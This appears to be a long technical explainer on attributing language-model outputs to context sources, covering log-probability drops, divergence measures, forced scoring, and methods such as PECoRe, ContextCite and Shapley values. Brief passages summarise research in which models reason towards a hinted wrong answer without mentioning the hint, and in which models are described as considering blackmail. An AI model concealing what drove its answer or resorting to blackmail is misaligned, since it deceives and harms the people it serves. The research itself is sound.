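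A source that affects only style also has a positive average drop. Suppose the note included the line "Keep it informal", and the model started 80% of its answers with "It" and 20% with "The bridge". Without the line, each beginning would have a probability of 0.50, and the year would be the same. The drop would be 0.47 nats for "It" and −0.92 nats for "The bridge", with an average of 0.19. A positive average therefore means that the source changed the model's responses, but possibly only their wording.

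This guarantee applies to responses sampled from the model's own distribution, but not to greedy decoding, where the drop for the single response can be negative.

### Probabilities, logarithms and odds

An experimenter could also subtract the probabilities themselves, or compare log-odds. The log-odds of a token are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is its probability. These scales can disagree widely about the size of a change:

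| Probability with the source | Probability without it | Difference in probability | Difference in log-probability (nats) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 4.50 | 6.79 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 2.31 |
| 1 in 10⁸ | 1 in 10¹² | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 9.21 |

When a token's probability falls from 0.999 to 0.99, its log-probability barely changes, but the chance of getting a different token rises tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The log-odds reflect this rise because they also depend on the total probability of all the other tokens. Someone reading one answer would hardly notice the difference, but it could matter to a company whose system answers the same question thousands of times a day.

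If removing the source lowers a token's probability from 1 in 10⁸ to 1 in 10¹², its log-probability drops by 9.21 nats, about twice the drop for "1931". But users would almost never see the token with or without the source, so the source makes no practical difference to them.

Vakilian and colleagues tested how much such tiny probabilities matter. They used 5,153 passages from LAMBADA, a test in which models predict the last word of a passage. They tried to find tokens that the longer context made more probable by comparing each token's probability given the full passage with its probability given only the last 32 tokens. When they selected tokens by the difference in probability, every token they picked was wrong in 5% to 14% of passages, depending on the threshold, compared with 20% to 34% when they used the log ratio. They attribute the gap to tokens with probabilities near zero, where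 small changes produce large ratios.

The problem should be smaller in attribution. Vakilian and colleagues searched among many candidate tokens, whereas an attribution experiment scores tokens that the model generated, which rarely have tiny probabilities given the full input. The problem is more likely to arise when someone edits a response or scores text from another source.

Log-odds have a different disadvantage in that they don't add up across tokens. In the bridge example, removing the note lowers the whole answer's log-odds by 5.64, but the drops for the five tokens add up to 8.50. Only log-probabilities give the exact split in the first table.

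### Longer answers

If the model had added ten filler tokens, each as likely without the note as with it, the summed drop would stay at 4.70 nats, but the mean would fall from 0.94 to 0.31 nats per token. Judged by the mean, the longer answer would seem to rely on the note only a third as much, although the year depends on it just as much as before.

The sum has the opposite weakness. If removing a source lowers the log-probability of each token in a 200-token answer by 0.03 nats, the total drop is 6 nats. That is more than the drop for the bridge answer, even though no single token depends much on the source. The drops for individual tokens distinguish this pattern from a large drop at a single token.

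When we compare several sources for the same span, the sum and the mean rank them in the same order, because the mean divides every source's drop by the same number of tokens.

### Measuring the whole next-token distribution

The log-probability drop uses only the probability of the token in the response. We can instead compare the two full next-token distributions at each position, for example by their KL divergence.

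The KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without a source can reveal changes that the chosen token's probability doesn't show. Suppose "It" has a probability of 0.80 in both cases. With the source, "The" has 0.15 and "1931" has 0.05. Without it, "The" has 0.05 and "1931" has 0.15. The probability of "It" doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.11 nats because the source affects which alternative is more likely.

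Summing the KL divergences at each token of a sampled response estimates the average drop in log-probability over all responses. This estimate usually varies less from sample to sample than the drop for a single response, because each term averages over every possible next token. The sum is better suited to studying what the model tends to write in a given situation, and the log-probability drop to studying the particular words it wrote.

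KL divergence can become very large when a token is probable under one input and nearly impossible under the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

A token's probability with or without the note can be at most twice the average of the two, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For the year in our example, it is 0.60. If the probability of "1931" without the note were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the log-probability drop would rise from 4.50 to 9.10, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence would rise only to 0.63. The divergence is therefore less sensitive to tiny probabilities than the log-probability drop, but less able to distinguish large effects from very large ones.

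The two kinds of measure often agree in practice. Vakilian and colleagues used the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence to find positions where the last 32 tokens were not enough. They compared the results with labels based mainly on how much the longer context raised the log-probability of the actual next token. With a threshold of 0.6, they found 80% to 90% of the positions labeled as needing longer context and wrongly flagged at most about 10% of the others.

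### PECoRe and human judgements

*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) compared several of these measures with human judgements. Its method, PECoRe, first looks for tokens in a translation that depend on earlier sentences, then for the words in those sentences that influenced them.

In the first step, the model translates a sentence with its context. The researchers then use forced scoring to score the same translation without the context, and compare the two next-token distributions at each position. They flag a token if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for that translation. They tested four measures:

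- The likelihood ratio is the token's probability with context, divided by the sum of its probabilities with and without context. For "1931" it is 0.90 / 0.91, or 0.99, and a value of 0.50 means no effect.
- P-CXMI is the log-probability drop, although the formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign.
- KL divergence compares the two full distributions.
- Context saliency uses gradients, which show how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in each input token, and takes the context's share of the total.

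The likelihood ratio equals 1 / (1 + e^(−drop)), so it ranks tokens in the same order as P-CXMI. The two measures can still flag different tokens, because the likelihood ratio compresses large drops and so changes which tokens lie more than one standard deviation above the average.

Sarti and colleagues tested the measures on English-to-French translations in which annotators had marked the words that depended on context. They used 250 examples from SCAT+, a set of film and television subtitles with ambiguous pronouns, and 400 handwritten examples from DiscEval-MT. Some of the handwritten examples also involve pronouns, and others involve words with several meanings. For instance, the English "bow" becomes "arc" if the previous sentence is about shooting and "ruban" if it is about wrapping a gift.

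KL divergence agreed with the annotators as well as or better than the likelihood ratio and P-CXMI. Those two did well when the model needed the context to translate the word correctly, but less well on the full sets, where many translations were correct without the context. For example, OpusMT Large, one of the models that Sarti and colleagues adapted to use context, translated 83% of the SCAT+ pronouns correctly, but only 58% were correct with the context and wrong without it. Context saliency agreed poorly with the annotators.

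Agreement with annotators measures plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish from faithfulness. The SCAT+ annotators marked only pronouns whose gender depended on context. So when a measure flagged the formal "votre" because earlier sentences used formal language, this counted as an error, even though the word did depend on context.

PECoRe also found mistakes caused by the context in unannotated Wikipedia translations. One model translated a rugby score of 26-00 as "26:00", apparently because the previous sentence gave a time of 10:00. Without that sentence, it wrote "26".

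### Results from newer models

Sarti and colleagues tested PECoRe mainly on small translation models and tried it on only a few examples from a 7-billion-parameter chat model. In one, they gave the model a text about an invented church built in 1877 and asked how old the church was. The model gave the wrong age but the right year, and PECoRe linked the year to the text. More recent work applies similar comparisons to general-purpose language models on a larger scale.

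Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to find which context sentence a model's answer relied on. They removed each sentence in turn, computed the divergence between the model's predictions with and without it at every position of the original answer, and added up the results. On three question sets and four models from the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, the top-scoring sentence was the correct one about 10.7% more often on average than with earlier methods.

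The test counts a sentence as correct if the dataset's creators labelled it as containing the answer, so it measures support more directly than reliance. The improvement also doesn't show that the Jensen–Shannon divergence works better than the log-probability drop, because the earlier methods differ from this one in other ways too. ContextCite, for example, fits a surrogate model to the results of many random removals. Adding up divergences across positions removes the upper limit of 0.69 nats, which applies to each position separately. Ten changes of 0.07 nats would add up to 0.70, more than the 0.60 for the year in our example.

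Liu and Chu measured changes in log-probability in 26 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They put a statement such as "Paris is part of France" in the context, asked which country Tokyo is in, and used forced scoring to measure how probable various sentences were as answers. Although repeating such a statement does not answer the question, having it in the context raised its log-probability as an answer by an average of 2.02 nats per token on six of the models. An increase of that size would make a seven-token sentence more than a million times as probable.

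The effect also appeared in the models' freely generated answers. With no added context, the six models answered 74.1% of the questions correctly on average. Accuracy fell to 55.9% after a true statement about something else, and to 46.5% after a false statement about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France". Models can therefore rely on text simply because it is in the context, even if it is irrelevant or wrong.

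Liu and Chu found that text in the context raised the probability of exact repetition less in larger models, but raised the probability of related sentences more. When the context was a statement of opinion, it increased the log-probability of repeating that statement by 3.91 nats per token in the smallest Qwen3 model and 3.35 in the largest. The increase for a different statement, which answered the question asked, was 0.06 in the smallest model and 0.27 in the largest. They suggest that larger models pick up more of the topic and style of the context. Similarly, a note about another bridge could raise the probability of "It opened in" without containing the year 1931. In the per-token split, most of the difference made by the note would fall on the words before the year.

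## How words already generated absorb the effect of the context

The size of a drop also depends on what the response has already stated. Suppose the model adds a second sentence to its answer, so that it reads: "It opened in 1931. Traffic has crossed it since 1931." The model took the year from the note, but only the first mention has a large drop. The second "1931" has a probability of 0.98 with the note and 0.97 without it, because the first sentence remains in the input and gives the year. The drop is 0.01 nats, compared with 4.50 nats for the first.

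This happens because the chain rule conditions each factor on all the earlier tokens. Once the response contains a fact, the model can predict later mentions from the response itself, so removing the original source has little effect on their probability. The tendency to repeat text from the context that Liu and Chu measured may help explain the 0.97, because a model processes its own earlier words as part of the same sequence.

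If the other words of the second sentence are equally probable with and without the note, scoring the second sentence given the first yields a drop of 0.01 nats, and scoring both sentences together yields a drop of 4.70 + 0.01 = 4.71 nats. The total still includes the dependence on the note, but nearly all of it comes from the first sentence.

This affects anyone who selects part of an answer and looks for its source. Because Cohen-Wang and colleagues score a selected statement given the "response so far", their score for the sentence about traffic would show almost no dependence on the note. The score is correct, but it measures only how much more probable the note makes the sentence after the model has written "It opened in 1931."

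### Direct and total effects

In the study of causation, a mediator is something that carries an effect from a cause to an outcome. Here, the note is the cause, the probability of the second "1931" is the outcome, and the prefix is a mediator. Forced scoring holds the prefix fixed while the note changes, so it measures a direct effect. The total effect also includes the note's effect through the prefix. Without the note, the model would usually have given another year in its first sentence and repeated it in the second.

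In one sense, even the direct effect can pass through the earlier words. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same response tokens in both runs, but the model's internal representations of those tokens can differ because it computes them from different inputs. Forced scoring therefore blocks only the part of the effect that depends on which words the model chose.

Let s be the span, p any prefix the model might have written before it, and p* the prefix it actually wrote. The two effects are:

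direct(s) = log P(s | c, q, p*) − log P(s | q, p*)

total(s) = log Σₚ P(p | c, q) × P(s | c, q, p) − log Σₚ P(p | q) × P(s | q, p)

Each sum is the average probability of the span over all possible prefixes, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. Statisticians call this marginalizing over the prefix.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only the first year can vary and all the other words stay the same. The first year is 1931 with a probability of 0.90 if the note is present and 0.01 if it is absent. Suppose also that after a different first year, the second year is 1931 with a probability of 0.30 if the note is present, because the model can correct itself, and 0.001 if it is absent. The averages are:

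- With the note: 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.912
- Without the note: 0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.0107

The total effect of the note on the second "1931" is the logarithm of 0.912 / 0.0107, or 4.45 nats. The direct effect is 0.01 nats.

We can also let the model write its prefix with the note and then remove the note before scoring the second year, or the other way round. This gives four average probabilities for the second "1931":

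| | Note present during scoring | Note absent during scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix written with the note | 0.912 | 0.873 |
| Prefix written without the note | 0.307 | 0.011 |

When the note is absent during scoring, changing only whether the model had it while writing the prefix accounts for 4.40 of the 4.45 nats. The note therefore affects the second year almost entirely through the first sentence. But it can also have a large direct effect. When the model wrote the prefix without the note (bottom row), adding the note during scoring raises the average probability from 0.011 to 0.307, a difference of 3.36 nats, because most of these prefixes contain a wrong year that the note can correct. So a small direct effect after one prefix doesn't imply a small one after others.

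Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, ran an experiment like the top-right cell of the table. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favored a wrong answer. They then took reasoning the model had written with the hint, cut it off after each sentence in turn, and pasted the beginning into a prompt without the hint. They generated 100 continuations from each point. The more of the reasoning they pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The text alone could therefore carry much of the hint's influence.

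The experiment used one piece of reasoning for each of 40 questions on which the hint had worked. Each piece was chosen because it ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Reasoning that ends in a certain answer would probably push a model towards that answer even if it had been generated without a hint. Estimating the average effect carried by the text would require sampling reasoning at random with the hint and comparing it with reasoning sampled without the hint.

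### Estimating the total effect by sampling

Nobody can add up all possible prefixes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens. An experimenter can instead estimate each average from a sample:

1. Generate many prefixes with the source in the input.
2. After each prefix, use forced scoring to find the probability of the span, then average these probabilities.
3. Remove the source and repeat both steps.
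4. Subtract the logarithm of the second average from the logarithm of the first.

The order of the operations matters, because the average of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the average.

Rare prefixes make the estimate unreliable. Without the note, only one prefix in 100 gives 1931 as the first year, but such prefixes account for about 90% of the average probability of the second "1931". A sample of 100 prefixes has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The estimated average would then be 0.001 instead of 0.0107, and the estimated total effect would be 6.82 nats instead of 4.45.

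Importance sampling, which Cao and Rimell used for tokenizations, can help with this. The experimenter reuses the prefixes written with the note, most of which contain 1931, and reweights them to represent what the model would write without the note. In the example, this gives a total effect of about 4.53 nats, which is slightly too high because the sample lacks the years that the note makes nearly impossible. With long prefixes, a few large weights can dominate the average.

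Sampling also makes it unclear where to score the span, because the new response may be different. If the model writes "I don't know when it opened", there may be no second sentence about traffic in which to score the year. An experimenter could add "Traffic has crossed it since" to every sampled response, but would then be measuring partly artificial text. Otherwise, the experimenter has to look for the same claim anywhere in the new response, which requires judging what the text means.

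### Word order and credit within a span

Absorption also happens within a single span. Suppose the model writes the year twice, as in "It opened in 1931 (MCMXXXI)." "1931" has a drop of 4.50 nats. If the Roman numeral's probability after "1931" is 0.98 with the note and 0.97 without it, its drop is only 0.01 nats, even though it carries the same information. If the model had written the Roman numeral first, with the same pattern of probabilities, the Roman numeral would have had the drop of 4.50 nats and "1931" the drop of 0.01.

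The effect of the context is split more evenly between words when the earlier ones give only part of the information. Suppose the model writes "It opened in the 1930s, in 1931." With the note, the probability is 0.94 for the decade and 0.957 for the year given the decade. Without the note, these fall to 0.20 and 0.05. The log-probability drops by 1.55 nats for the decade and 2.95 for the year, which add up to the same 4.50 nats as before.

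So a highlighted token marks where the note's information first made a difference, which may not be the word the reader cares about. If an interface colors each word by its log-probability drop, the decade will look moderately dependent on the note, and the exact year will look less dependent than it would without the decade before it. Adding up the drops over the whole phrase avoids this problem if the phrase includes the first mention.

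A similar shortcut can affect training. Models usually learn to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle by Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) in which a model must find the path from the center of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. After the first step, each remaining step is easy to predict from the one before, so the model gets too little training signal about the first step, which is the only real choice. On graphs with 2, 5 and 20 arms, models trained in the usual way found the right path 50%, 20% and 5% of the time, the same as guessing the arm. Correct earlier tokens also make later ones easy to predict when computing an attribution score, but that computation involves no learning.

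### Prefixes the model would not have written

Forced scoring can also cause the opposite problem, because once the experimenter removes a source, the prefix may be text the model would almost never have written. Sarti and colleagues give an example from translation into French. When earlier sentences show that "they" refers to women or feminine nouns, the model writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" ("Are they at the hotel?"). Without those sentences, it would write "Ils sont à l'hôtel?", which uses the masculine pronoun and a different word order. To score the pronoun "elles" without the context, PECoRe forces the model to start with "Sont-", after which the most likely continuation is "ils".

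Sarti and colleagues remark that this amounts to predicting the next token of a new sentence that begins with a forced prefix from the contextual translation. This sentence is neither the original translation nor the one the model would have produced without context. The comparison still usefully isolates the choice between "elles" and "ils", but it leaves out the effect of the context on word order.

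The prefix becomes less natural as the response grows. If a response states three separate facts from the context, and each has a probability of 0.01 without it, the model would write all three without the context about once in a million attempts. The terms after these facts measure how the model continues this unusual text.

This can make unrelated words look dependent on the source. Suppose a more cautious model, after writing "It opened in 1931." without the note, would often continue with "However, I can't confirm this." The first word of the next sentence, "Traffic", might then have a probability of 0.30 with the note and 0.10 without it. The word carries no information about the year, but its log-probability drops by 1.10 nats because the model's own answer now contains an unsupported claim, which changes what it is likely to write next.

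Unnatural text can also hide an effect. Macar and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning of models that were considering blackmail. Some sentences came from people, other models, or other responses by the same model. Others were written by the model itself, which generated many candidates at that exact point until one had the desired meaning. The sentences taken from elsewhere had no visible effect on the nearby text in 25% to 28% of cases, compared with 11% for the model's own. They also changed the rate of blackmail much less. These results show that models can react differently to text they would not have produced at that point, but they don't measure the error in a likelihood score, because inserting a sentence isn't the same as removing a source.

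### Scoring more of the response

The remedy that needs the least compute is to score the first mention of a fact instead of a later one, which takes the same two forward passes as any other forced comparison. A text search can find the first "1931", but it can miss an earlier mention of the same fact in other words. If the response had begun with "It opened in the same year as the Empire State Building", that sentence would already imply the year, so the first "1931" would show only a small drop in likelihood.

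Scoring the whole response avoids this search and takes no extra computation. The total includes the source's effect on the first mention, wherever it is, and every other effect, such as those on style and word order. In a long response with many facts, a single total can't show which source led to which claim.

DeltaTrace can use the whole response, including the model's reasoning, as its target. It scores the same response tokens in two runs, one with the original input and one with all the input tokens under study replaced by a token that normally marks the end of a text. It then works backwards through the model's calculations and divides the drop in log-probability among the input tokens, so that their shares add up to the total drop. Tokens that made the response less probable get negative shares. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many tokens are under study.

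If the target is only the final answer, DeltaTrace measures the direct effect, with the earlier text held fixed. Liang and colleagues scored only the answer tokens on 400 puzzles about tracking the values of variables. The input tokens their method ranked highest, limited to 10% to 30% of the input depending on the puzzle, still included 88% of the labeled evidence. Absorption may still have occurred, because a method can rank the right tokens first even if all their scores are tiny.

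### Tracing links backwards

A reader who selects the sentence about traffic may still want to know where the year came from. To trace it, some methods first attribute the selected sentence to everything before it, including the response so far, and then attribute the most important earlier parts of the response in the same way.

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed why this may be necessary. They gave Qwen3-8B long texts in which it had to find several pieces of information, and scored the tokens with AttnLRP, which passes importance scores backwards through a model's layers. As the model's reasoning grew longer, the reasoning's share of the scores rose from about 80% to over 90%. The highest-scoring tenth of the input tokens contained 26% of the relevant ones when the model answered directly, but less than 10% when it reasoned first. This ranking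 excluded the model's own tokens, so the input's scores had become less accurate as well as a smaller share of the total.

Their method, FlashTrace, starts with the final answer and scores all the text before it. It then uses the reasoning tokens' scores as weights in a second round to find where those tokens came from. One round takes about as much compute as a forward pass, whereas repeating a standard method for every reasoning token can take hours. Pan and colleagues note that their score measures how much of a token's representation reaches the target, rather than a direct causal effect, so they test it separately by removing tokens.

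Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, count all the routes at once. They turn the scores for each generated token into shares that add up to 1. Suppose the first sentence about the bridge gets 0.9 of its influence from the note and 0.1 from the question. The second sentence gets 0.8 from the first sentence, 0.1 directly from the note and 0.1 from the question. The note's total share in the second sentence is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. If A is the matrix of all direct shares and I is the identity matrix, the total shares are:

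Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The first power of A covers direct links, the second covers routes with one intermediate step, and so on. The series ends because no token can influence an earlier one. On models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, adding these indirect routes improved the quality of existing attribution methods by up to 40% on average.

The calculation assumes that influence is never negative and that the shares along a route can be multiplied. Converting scores to shares also discards their size. If removing the note lowered the log-probability of "I hope this helps" by 0.002 nats and removing the question lowered it by 0.001, the note would get two thirds of the credit for a phrase that hardly depends on either.

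A more basic problem is that multiplying the links in a chain of dependence can overstate how much a phrase depends on the context. The first sentence depends on the note, and "I hope this helps" may depend on the first sentence, because the model would not close that way without giving an answer. But without the note, the model might have answered "It opened in 1930. I hope this helps." The closing phrase depends on there being an answer but not on the note, so multiplying the two links would wrongly count it as depending on the note.

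In conversations, the links can extend across many messages. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that tells a customer their insurance will pay a full refund. A single round of attribution gave the highest score to the preceding message, which confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about insurance. The claim came from the customer's earlier mention of a health problem and from a booking record, which the assistant had combined in an intermediate message. Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse.

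The Tokengeist method selects up to three earlier messages at each stage and traces back up to eight stages. On four open models, it found 82% to 94% of the original sources, compared with 11% to 38% using a single stage. In the worst case, it needs on the order of 3⁸, or about 6,600, attribution runs, although it avoids tracing the same message twice.

Language models wrote the answer key for this test, and people reviewed only a small part of it. The test also measures where information came from more directly than it measures what the model relied on. Even a simple method that compared the meaning of messages, without using the model's internals, improved from 59% to 81% on one of the two datasets when Tang and colleagues applied it in stages. Tokengeist treats each message as one unit, so it would not trace the second "1931" to the first within the same answer. Tang and colleagues leave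 tracing within a message to future work.

### Regenerating the response

The most direct way to include changes to the prefix is to remove the source and let the model write a new response. This avoids forced prefixes but takes far more compute, because the model must generate tokens one at a time. In one set of experiments, Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each sentence, which would be 5,000 continuations for reasoning with 50 sentences.

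Some of the differences between two responses come from chance, because the software samples each token. An experimenter can remove this variation by reusing the same random numbers. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (Draxler, Will and colleagues, 2025) proves that once these numbers are fixed, the earlier text determines every later token.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea with the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. With the note, the logits for "1931", "1928" and "1930" are 5.00, 2.29 and 1.89. If the random numbers are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, the totals are 5.30, 3.19 and 2.39, so the model writes "1931". Without the note, the logits might be −4.61, −3.91 and −2.53. With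 the same random numbers, the totals become −4.31, −3.01 and −2.03, so the model writes "1930" unless some other year has a higher total. It then continues from "1930", so the second sentence can change too.

*Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recorded random numbers in this way to produce altered versions of student writing. If the numbers weren't recorded, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) can infer numbers that would have produced the observed text.

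*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that reusing random numbers always raises the probability of the token that the model originally chose. The size of this bias varies. For the Velden bridge, the original "1931" would reappear without the note in about 1.1% of cases instead of 1%. For the famous bridge, whose year had a probability of 0.95 with the note and 0.80 without it, the rate would be about 84% instead of 80%. Independent samples are therefore better for estimating how often the model would give each answer without the source, while paired regeneration is suited to showing how one answer might have changed.

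## From single removals to scores for many sources

The note about the Velden bridge has only three sentences, so it takes little effort to remove each one and score the answer again. Real contexts are much longer. In TyDi QA, a set of questions about whole Wikipedia articles, the contexts that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used had 166 sentences on average and up to 872. Removing each sentence separately is slow at that length, and it misses effects that appear only when several sentences are absent together.

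To compare the methods, suppose that the probability of "1931" after "It opened in" depends on which of the note's sentences remain. There are eight ways to keep or remove three sentences:

| Sentences that remain | Combinations | Probability of "1931" | Log-probability (nats) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opening year, with or without the others | 4 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| The granite towers, but not the opening year | 2 | 0.03 | −3.51 | −3.48 |
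| Neither of these | 2 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |

The sentence about traffic lanes never matters. The hint from the granite towers helps only if the opening year is missing.

### Leave-one-out and AttriBoT

Leave-one-out scores each source by how much the log-probability drops when the experimenter removes only that source. The sentence with the opening year scores 3.40 nats and the other two score zero. The scores add up to 3.40 nats, but removing the whole note lowers the log-probability by 4.50 nats. The difference of 1.10 nats is due to the hint from the towers, which has no effect while the year is present.

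For n sources, leave-one-out takes n + 1 forward passes, one with the full context and one for each removal. Liu and colleagues developed AttriBoT to make this practical for large models. Reusing stored results for the text before each removed source skips about half of the computation. This should double the speed, but in practice it made the method about 1.6 times as fast.

AttriBoT can also score whole paragraphs first, keep only the highest-scoring ones, and then score their sentences. To score 100 sentences directly, a model processes about 10,000 sentences in total, 100 in the first pass and 99 in each of the 100 passes that leave one sentence out. If the sentences form ten equal paragraphs and the experimenter keeps the best two, the model processes 1,000 sentences to score the paragraphs and 400 more to score the remaining sentences, which is about a seventh as many in total.

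The shortcut assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences separately. In the bridge example, removing the paragraph has an effect of 4.50 nats, and the separate effects add up to 3.40 nats. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the two quantities had a correlation of 0.97 for Llama 3.1 70B.

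Scoring the response with a smaller model of the same family saves more computation. On HotpotQA, the correlation with the 70-billion-parameter model's scores was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model.

Together, these shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast. Attributing a response then takes about a thirtieth as long as generating it. Liu and colleagues judged accuracy by how highly each method ranked the sources with unusually high exact leave-one-out scores. With similar or less computation, AttriBoT did better than ContextCite, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. This comparison favors AttriBoT, because the other methods don't try to reproduce leave-one-out scores.

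### Averaging over all combinations

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, give an example of sources that work only together. A model has to decide whether Alice or Charlie is taller, and the context contains the sentences "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". Adding either sentence to an empty context hardly raises the probability of the right answer, but adding it when the other is already there raises it a lot.

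The Shapley value deals with this by averaging a source's effect over every possible set of other sources. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, in game theory, as a way to divide a group's gains among its members. If N is the set of all n sources and v(R) is the span's score when the context contains only the sources in R, the Shapley value of source i is:

φᵢ = Σ over all R ⊆ N∖{i} of [|R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n!] × [v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R)]

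The first bracket is the probability that, in a random ordering of all the sources, exactly the sources in the set R come before source i. The second is the effect of adding source i to R.

In the bridge example, the sentence about the towers comes before the sentence about the opening year in half of all orderings. In those orderings, adding the opening-year sentence raises the log-probability of "1931" by 3.40 nats. In the other half, adding it raises the log-probability by 4.50 nats, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.95 nats. The sentence about the towers adds 1.10 nats if it comes before the opening-year sentence and nothing if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.55 nats. The sentence about the lanes has a value of zero. Shapley values always add up to the effect of all the sources together, which for this note is 4.50 nats.

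The shares depend on the scale of the scores. On the log scale, the towers receive 12% of the total. If v(R) is the probability itself, as in one version that Wang and colleagues describe, the opening year gets 0.88 and the towers get 0.01, about 1% of the total.

An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the sources. The number of subsets grows from eight for three sentences to about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98, so in practice experimenters draw random orderings, add the sources one at a time, and average the change in score that each source produces. With 98 sentences, even 20 orderings take more than 1,900 forward passes. Wang and colleagues point out that the estimates are poor unless experimenters use many orderings, which takes a lot of compute.

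### How ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to get useful scores from far fewer passes. Its input is a model, a question, a context divided into d sources, and a span to explain. The procedure has five steps:

1. Decide at random whether to keep or remove each source, with equal chances, and record the choices as a list v of ones and zeros.
2. Build the shortened context and use forced scoring to get the probability of the original span.
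3. Convert this probability p into log-odds.
4. Repeat these steps n times, for example 32 times, with new random choices.
5. Fit a linear surrogate model that predicts the log-odds from the choices, and use its weights as the attribution scores.

The surrogate model has the form:

ŷ(v) = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here b is the prediction for an empty context, and each weight w is the predicted change in log-odds from including a source. The fit uses LASSO regression, which minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero.

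Fitting the surrogate to all eight versions of the bridge note, without a penalty, gives b = −4.32 and weights of 6.23 for the opening year, 0.56 for the towers and 0 for the lanes. Each prediction is off by 0.28 because the towers matter only when the year is missing, and a sum of separate effects cannot express that. The error is small compared with the difference of almost 7 between the highest and lowest log-odds.

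Cohen-Wang and colleagues use log-odds because a linear model can predict any number, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. For long spans, log-odds are almost the same as log-probabilities, because the log-odds equal ln p − ln(1 − p) and the second term is close to zero when p is small. A 50-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.90 has a log-probability of −5.27 and log-odds of −5.26. A source's weight for such a sentence is therefore close to a change in log-probability, measured in nats. The two scales differ for a single token with a high probability, which is why the opening year gets a weight of 6.23 but a Shapley value of 3.95.

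### Why 32 passes can be enough

In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 ablations to fit the surrogate for a 98-sentence context about Antarctica. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but LASSO can if only a few of the weights matter, which was often the case. When they removed sentences one at a time from news articles and Wikipedia pages, usually only a small number changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more.

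According to a known result in statistics, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to k log d, where k is the number of sources that matter and d is the total number of sources. If k stays the same, going from 98 sentences to 196 requires only about 15% more ablations. Doubling the number of relevant sentences to find would double the number of ablations.

Because ContextCite removes sources at random, its weights describe a source's effect when roughly half of the context is missing. If each of 98 sentences has an even chance of being kept, between 39 and 59 of them remain about 97% of the time. Leave-one-out describes a source's effect in the context the model actually received, which is closer to the question of what the response relied on. The two methods agree if the sources' effects add up. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the response's probability,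 and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

Kernel SHAP, an earlier method, fits a similar surrogate but gives most of the weight to subsets that keep almost all or almost none of the sources. This weighting is chosen so that the surrogate's coefficients are Shapley values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite, which weights subsets equally, identified sources with larger removal effects than Kernel SHAP did, especially with few ablations.

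They estimate that 32 ablations take 32 times as much compute as generating the response. An experimenter can run the ablations in parallel and reuse the results to explain any other statement in the same response.

### Two standard tests

The top-k log-probability drop measures whether a method finds the most influential sources. The experimenter removes the k highest-scoring sources together and calculates how much the span's log-probability drops. In the bridge example, any method that ranks the opening year first has a top-1 drop of 3.40 nats, and one that ranks the lanes first has a drop of zero.

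The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, also takes the less important sources into account. The experimenter draws new random subsets of the sources and adds up the attribution scores in each one, and this sum is the method's prediction. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the span's actual probabilities given each subset, so it is 1 if the method ranks the subsets perfectly.

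Over the eight versions of the note, the LDS is 0.95 for the ContextCite weights and 0.94 for the leave-one-out scores. Leave-one-out misses the hint from the towers, but its LDS is only slightly lower because the opening year determines most of the order of the versions. The LDS uses only ranks, so multiplying all the scores by ten wouldn't change it, and it can't show whether the scores are the right size.

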